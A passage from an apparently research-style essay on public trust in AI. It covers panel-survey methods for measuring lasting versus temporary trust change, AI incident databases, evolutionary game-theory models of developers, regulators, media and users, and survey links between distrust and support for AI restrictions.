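Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the first two answers, and *β*, which is unrelated to the *β* above, measures how predictable people are. If *φ* is 0.5, both answers are equally useful and people are returning to a baseline. The closer *φ* is to 1, the more their changes last. Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions asked between 2006 and 2014 in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Most of the changes they found looked like temporary shifts or measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021)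 describes a second method for separating lasting from temporary change.

The 2020 test shows whether individuals' trust changes relative to each other's, so it can miss the effect of a famous accident, which may affect nearly everyone. If an accident lowered everyone's trust by five points for good, the constant *c* would absorb the whole change and *φ* would stay the same. The survey's interviews were also two years apart. A loss that halves every 13.5 months would be 71% gone by the next interview, so it would look mostly temporary even though people had felt it for a long time.

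In *Stability and change in political trust*, Devine and Valgarðsson (2023) used six panel surveys from five countries to study trust in governments and politicians. In the Swiss panel, 58% of people moved by no more than one category over 19 years. In the Netherlands, answers differed from the first survey by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 13 months, and by 0.15 after 145 months. If every change had lasted and new ones had kept adding to it at random, the second figure should have been about 3.3 times the first, but it was only 1.4 times as large. The comparison is rough because part of the early difference must come from careless or inconsistent answers, but the result still fits a return to a baseline much better than it fits a build-up of lasting changes.

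In the Dutch data, when a party lost its place in government after an election, its supporters' trust in politicians fell by about one point on an 11-point scale. The gap between supporters of winning and losing parties closed after about a year. If 90% of a gap closes in 12 months, *k* is about 0.17, more than three times the value in the invented example. But trust may recover faster from an election loss than from an accident, because an election has a clear end and the losing party gets another chance a few years later.

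The main exception is young people, whose political trust changed much more than that of older adults in the panels that included them. Valgarðsson (2024) found tentative signs in *The recession generation?* that a major event may have a lasting effect on the trust of people who are young when it happens. If that also holds for AI, an incident could slowly lower the national baseline as the people who were young at the time come to make up more of the adult population. A model with one baseline for everybody would not capture this slow decline.

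Damage can also last even when trust recovers. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) models trust between organisations that both cooperate and compete. In its model, a serious betrayal permanently lowers the highest level trust can reach. In simulations where a partner cooperated for 35 periods after a betrayal, trust typically ended at 111% of its earlier level, but at only 79% in the worst case. The paper calls this "incomplete recovery", even though the typical figure is above 100%. Trust had probably been well below its ceiling before the betrayal, so it still had room to grow under the new one. A pollster who stopped measuring when trust regained its old level would conclude that the damage was over, even though trust could no longer rise as high as it could have before the betrayal.

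### What fitting a model would take

To estimate whether an incident's effect lasts, researchers could split the loss into a permanent share, *q*, and a share that fades:

$$T_t=b_t+x_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-qL\,I_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=(1-k)\,x_t-(1-q)L\,I_t+G\,S_t$$

Here *x* is how far trust is from its current baseline. If *q* is zero, the model reduces to the first one. If *q* is 0.2, a ten-point loss includes two points that never come back. The two cases are hard to tell apart after one incident. A year later, trust would be 5.4 points down if the whole loss fades and 6.3 points down if a fifth of it is permanent. After three years, the figures would be 1.6 and 3.3. A pollster with a design effect like Annenberg's would need about 8,000 respondents per poll to detect even a two-point difference between one poll before the incident and one long after it. Yet ten such incidents, one a year, would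 permanently lower the baseline by 20 points.

Yearly polls such as Gallup's are too far apart to estimate *k*, because by the next poll almost half of the loss in the first example would be gone and another incident might have happened. Monthly figures would be much better, and the Morning Consult surveys that Laughlin used could supply them. Those surveys include between 700 and 5,000 interviews a month for each brand. Chance alone could move OpenAI's net trust from one month to the next by nearly eight points with 700 interviews and by about three with 5,000, so a recovery of half a point a month would only show up over a year or more.

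The ideal data would come from questioning the same people about AI every month, although being asked so often might make them pay more attention to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has questioned a panel about AI twice, so a third round would be enough for Kiley and Vaisey's test.

Researchers could also pool polls that ask different questions. *A crisis of political trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,377 surveys of trust in institutions such as governments and the police to estimate trust for each year from 1958 to 2019. According to PoliSciData, the study treated each result as a noisy measure of an underlying level of trust, which made it possible to separate brief swings from lasting change. Polls on AI cover only a few years. Many also measure fear or expected harm, so a similar model might mix trust with risk perception.

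The model also needs a list of incidents, and existing databases differ in what they count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218. People edit the first, and language models sort the events in the second. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged records from these two and a third database into 1,901 incidents. It used a language model to identify records of the same event, and counted later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident.

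That rule would be a mistake in a model of trust, although it makes sense for counting harms. People may first learn of an old accident from a lawsuit. The model needs the date when the public learned of an event, which can be weeks after it happened, as with the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash in 2016.

Most of the incidents in these databases also went almost unnoticed, so they can't all have the same *L*. It would be safer to weight each incident by its severity, rated from a description that leaves out how the public reacted, than by its news coverage. Editors may give an incident more coverage because readers are already worried about AI, and the model would then count an effect of low trust as a cause. Successes would need a separate list, which would be incomplete because no one can list the problems that companies caught and never disclosed.

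The effect of an incident may also differ between countries. Laughlin found that, in the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia and fell by 1.4 points in the United States, although people in both countries could read about the same failures. A model with one *L* and no national trends could not explain this difference.

When there are too few polls, many different explanations will fit them. Average net trust in the ten AI brands that Laughlin tracked was 6.2 in January 2025, 12.1 in October 2025 and 8.5 in April 2026. At least two explanations give the April figure. Trust could have been returning to a baseline of 6.2 after an unusually good year, with a *k* of about 0.15 and no incident. Or the baseline could have risen to 12.1, and an incident in January 2026 could have lowered trust by 4.2 points, with a *k* of 0.05.

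But if nothing else happened, the first version puts net trust in October 2026 at about 7.1 and the second at 9.5. A good test of any model is to publish such forecasts before the polls come out and see whether they beat the simple guess that trust will stay the same. That guess may be hard to beat in ordinary months, so the most useful forecasts would be for the months after a major incident. One success would not be enough. In Navigator Research's polls, the net rating of AI rose by ten points between September and October 2026, and a model that predicted a rise that month might only have been lucky.

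Researchers would also have to account for other causes of changes in trust, especially fear of job losses and changes of president, or they would wrongly attribute the effects of those causes to incidents. A model that passed all these tests could still fail later, because developers and regulators may work harder to prevent incidents when trust falls, and the model does not include this effect.

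## What happens when developers and regulators react to public trust?

Incidents change public trust, which in turn affects how many incidents follow. When trust falls, some people stop using a product, journalists look harder at the company, and politicians find more support for strict rules. This pressure gives developers a reason to be careful, and it eases when trust returns. Regulators also react, and their restrictions can prevent incidents directly. For example, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the cars could no longer cause accidents there.

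A forecast that treats incidents as random outside events leaves out how developers and regulators react to public trust. Even the model in which one controversy leads to the next includes no decisions. Since 2024, The Anh Han of Teesside University and various co-authors have modelled these decisions with evolutionary game theory.

### How successful behaviour spreads

In classical game theory, players work out their best move. In evolutionary game theory, they copy others who are doing better, so strategies that pay better become more common. If a share *x* of developers build safe systems and the rest build unsafe ones, the replicator equation gives the speed at which *x* changes:

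$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,(f_{\text{safe}}-f_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here *f* is the average payoff of each strategy. Suppose 20% of developers are safe and the average payoff of being safe is 0.5 higher than that of being unsafe. The share of safe developers then grows at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, or eight percentage points per unit of time. At 99%, it would grow at only half a percentage point per unit of time, because few unsafe developers are left to switch.

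The payoffs also change, because they depend on what users and regulators do, and users and regulators are at the same time copying the most successful members of their own groups.

### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups. Users either trust an AI system and use it, or do neither. Developers build safe or unsafe systems. Regulators either enforce the rules or don't, to avoid the expense.

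In one of their examples, the user gains 4 from each use of a safe system and less from an unsafe one, which may do more harm than good. Each use, whether safe or unsafe, brings the developer 4 in revenue and the regulator 4 in funding. Safety costs the developer 0.5. A regulator who enforces the rules spends 0.5 and fines unsafe developers 1.5.

In the basic version, users can't tell a diligent regulator from a lazy one, so enforcement costs regulators money and gains them nothing. They stop enforcing, and developers then stop spending on safety. Users keep using unsafe AI if it is still better than no AI, and otherwise abandon it. Larger fines would not help, because regulators would not impose them.

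Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the government rewards regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. In the other, users refuse to use AI unless the regulator has a good reputation. The table shows what a regulator gains by enforcing the rules when everyone is willing to use AI. It assumes a cost of 0.5 for punishing an unsafe developer and, in the last three rows, a reward of 2.

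| Version | Gain if all developers are safe | Gain if all are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Reward for catching unsafe developers | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Reward, and users trust only regulators who enforce | +3.5 | +5.0 |
| The same, but enforcement costs 5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

With the reward alone, regulators benefit from enforcement only while there are enough unsafe developers to catch. When regulators crack down, developers become safe. Enforcement then looks like a waste of money, so regulators stop, unsafe developers return, and the cycle repeats.

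In this example, developers do better by being safe while more than a third of regulators enforce the rules, and regulators do better by enforcing them while more than a third of developers are unsafe. The equations imply that, as long as everyone keeps using AI, the share of unsafe developers averages exactly a third over a full cycle. Doubling the fine would leave that average unchanged and halve the average share of regulators who enforce, from a third to a sixth, because a heavier fine deters developers with less enforcement. To get more safe developers, the government would have to lower the cost of enforcement or increase the reward for it.

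Conditional trust breaks the cycle because a regulator who stops enforcing saves 0.5 but loses 4 in funding, even when every developer is safe. A regulator would still gain by enforcing if only some users insisted on it and the rest used AI regardless, as long as more than an eighth of users insisted (0.5 divided by 4).

The remedy fails when enforcement is too expensive, as it might be for the most advanced systems, which only well-paid experts with a lot of computing power can test. Conditional trust can then leave people worse off. If they would have benefited even from unsafe AI, they now go without it because no regulator can afford to check its safety.

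The weakest assumption is that regulators earn money when people use AI. This could be true of a private auditor, or of an agency funded by fees from AI companies. But an agency funded by a legislature might receive more money after a disaster, which would weaken its incentive to prevent one.

### When journalists do the checking

Users can reward good regulators or developers only if they know which ones are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added commentators, who either spend resources investigating or guess. When commentators investigated developers and reported honestly, developers built safe systems even though regulators did not enforce anything. When commentators investigated regulators instead, enforcement was still necessary, and the results were much like those with conditional trust.

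Commentators also need a reason to investigate instead of guessing. Suppose that all users follow their advice, that a guess is wrong half the time, and that a commentator loses 1 in reputation for a wrong report. If the effort of investigating is equivalent to losing 0.5, investigating is better for the commentator than guessing with any positive reward for being right. If the effort is equivalent to losing 5, the reward has to be more than 9.

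A second media model, from *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), has no regulators. The paper gives a real example of media pressure on a developer. In May 2024, Google's new AI search answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread from social media to the press, and Google improved the feature.

Users in this model can always adopt AI, never adopt it, follow free media that guess, or pay for good media. In one example, good media cost 0.05 and are right 90% of the time. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. Developers earn 0.4 from each sale and pay 0.2 for safety. Developers then earn more by being safe only if more than 62.5% of users follow good media. But users do better paying for good media than always adopting only while fewer than about 88%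 of developers are safe.

Once nearly all products are safe, users stop paying for information, and unsafe developers take advantage of them. Good media then become valuable again, and the cycle repeats. This resembles the cycle of enforcement, except that here users are the ones who relax.

A worse outcome than the cycle is a collapse into unsafe products that nobody uses. The population cycled when half of developers were safe at the start, but collapsed when only 45% were. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then tried nearly 1.2 million starting mixes, with somewhat different costs, and 38.6% collapsed. In simulations of small populations where people occasionally tried something new at random, the population could escape the collapse. This suggests that a few people willing to experiment can matter a great deal after trust has gone.

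### Trust as checking less

In all the models so far, trusting an AI system means using it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead defines trust as reduced monitoring. A person checks a partner's behaviour every time until the partner has behaved well often enough, then checks only occasionally. This saves effort. It can also protect a good relationship, because the person misses some honest mistakes, while someone who checks every time and always retaliates can ruin the relationship over one mistake.

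Trust in this sense is close to confidence, because it comes from the partner's record, and it is easy to observe. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its programming tool Claude Code let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users did so more often. Some of the difference may come from who keeps using the tool, or from improvements in the tool itself.

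Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, applied this definition to users and developers who deal with each other repeatedly. Some users always adopt AI, some never do, and some check. One kind of checker starts to trust after three good rounds and then checks a quarter of the time, which comes to fewer than five checks in ten rounds. Regulators appear only as a fixed penalty for unsafe developers. Bashir and colleagues found three simple long-run outcomes:

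| Outcome | Condition for it to last |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts AI, and developers build unsafe systems | Unsafe AI harms its users on balance |
| Everyone adopts unsafe AI | Unsafe AI still benefits its users, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Everyone adopts safe AI | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

Two of these conditions can hold at once. If unsafe AI harms its users and the penalty is large, the population can settle either on safe AI that everyone adopts or on unsafe AI that nobody adopts. Once users have left, developers have no sales, so they have no reason to pay for safety, however large the penalty is. A strict law passed after a disaster might therefore come too late to restore trust unless some users are willing to try AI again.

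Checking helps even users who don't check, because it can make safe development more profitable than unsafe development. In the main example, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first bad round. If all other users adopt AI without checking, a developer earns more by being safe when more than about 11% of users check.

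Keeping even that many people checking is difficult. When every developer is safe, people who never check do slightly better than people who do, so others copy them. In simulations with a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, a low checking cost kept developers safe, a medium one produced cycles, and a high one led to unsafe AI that hardly anyone adopted. Even with a low checking cost, developers can't stay safe forever, because the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, but they may stay safe for a long time if checking costs almost nothing.

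Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. These users kept experimenting, so a few were always checking, and developers stayed safe at higher checking costs.

### Do distrustful people want AI slowed or banned?

Surveys can test one link in this loop: whether people who distrust AI or see it as dangerous want the government to restrict it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023. The sample came from online panels and matched the census on traits such as age and income.

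One set of questions was about slowing AI development, and another was about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. For each attitude, the table shows the difference in support, in standard deviations, between people one standard deviation apart on that attitude but alike in the other respects measured.

| Attitude | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, at equal perceived risk | Bans | Bans, at equal perceived risk |
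|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support for restrictions. People who distrust AI also tend to support restrictions, but people who distrust the government tend to oppose them. If an incident lowered all three kinds of trust by one standard deviation and left perceived risk unchanged, these figures imply that support for slowing AI would rise by 0.16 and support for bans would hardly change. Incidents are therefore more likely to increase demand for bans by raising perceived risk than by lowering trust.

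The result for trust in government needs some care because two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is not quite the same as trusting them. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the figure at equal perceived risk fell to 0.08 for both slowing AI and bans. Before any adjustment, people who said they trusted governments were less keen on slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they tended to trust AI and its makers too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyzed 14,239 observations, also found that perceived risk was related to people's preferences on regulation, but it found no significant relationship between those preferences and trust in government.

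All of these comparisons are between people at one time, so they can't show that frightening someone makes them want a ban. A general dislike of AI could explain both the fear and the support for a ban. The same problem affects the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), in which 83% of people who were very negative about AI thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who were very positive.

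Support for bans also depends on the alternative offered. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove it is safe. But in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 66% chose required safety standards and 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems. A temporary ban was more popular only when the alternative was no rules. The AIMS survey asked about bans without offering standards as an alternative, so its respondents may have been expressing general support for control.

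Public demand for AI rules may influence actual rules less than fear influences that demand, as the widespread doubts about government policy in the CBS News poll suggest.

### How far to believe the models

In all the game models, safety needs both some vigilance and some penalty, such as a fine or lost sales. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Han is an author of every model and they share many assumptions. Nobody has fitted them to real data.

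One shared assumption is that users differ only in their strategy and judge regulators by performance. Real judgements are partly political. In the Pew Research Center surveys, for example, Democrats and Republicans shifted in opposite directions. If everyone judged regulators only by party, regulators would gain nothing by enforcing the rules. But in the example above, only an eighth of users needed to trust conditionally, so conditional trust could survive even if many users were partisan.

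The models with conditional trust also assume that people stop using AI when they lose trust in whoever oversees it. But the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans' use of AI rose while their views of it soured. This is closer to the outcome in which people adopt AI they consider unsafe because it is useful to them. If trust has little effect on sales, developers have less to fear from losing it, and regulators have to rely more on penalties to deter unsafe development.

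Users in the models also learn quickly who is safe, at least if they pay to check, but 76% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. Media errors are random in the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, while real outlets may be biased in one direction. An outlet that calls every developer unsafe gives careful developers no advantage. Spillover from scandals would also shrink that advantage. If a scandal hurt careful developers 40% as much as the culprit, the most they could gain from safety in the example with good media would fall from 0.32 to about 0.19, which is less than the 0.2 that safety costs them.

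The most serious omission is rare catastrophe. Suppose an unsafe system gives its user a payoff of 4 in 999 uses out of 1,000, and a loss of 5,000 in the other. The average is a loss of about 1 per use, so users in these models, who respond to average payoffs, would abandon it. Real people copy neighbours they can see, and nearly all of those neighbours would be doing well, so everyone could adopt the system before the first disaster. If the loss fell on other people, even a perfectly informed user might keep using the system. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to society as a whole.

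Cycles also depend on people being able to change their minds. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models competition between an AI that seeks its users' approval and one that checks its own actions for harm. In the model, once everyone has adopted the second kind, they can't go back. This is good if the AI's definition of harm matches the community's, but it also locks in any harm that appears only after everyone has adopted the AI. In the cycling models, unsafe AI eventually makes people vigilant again, but renewed vigilance can't undo damage that comes late enough or is large enough.
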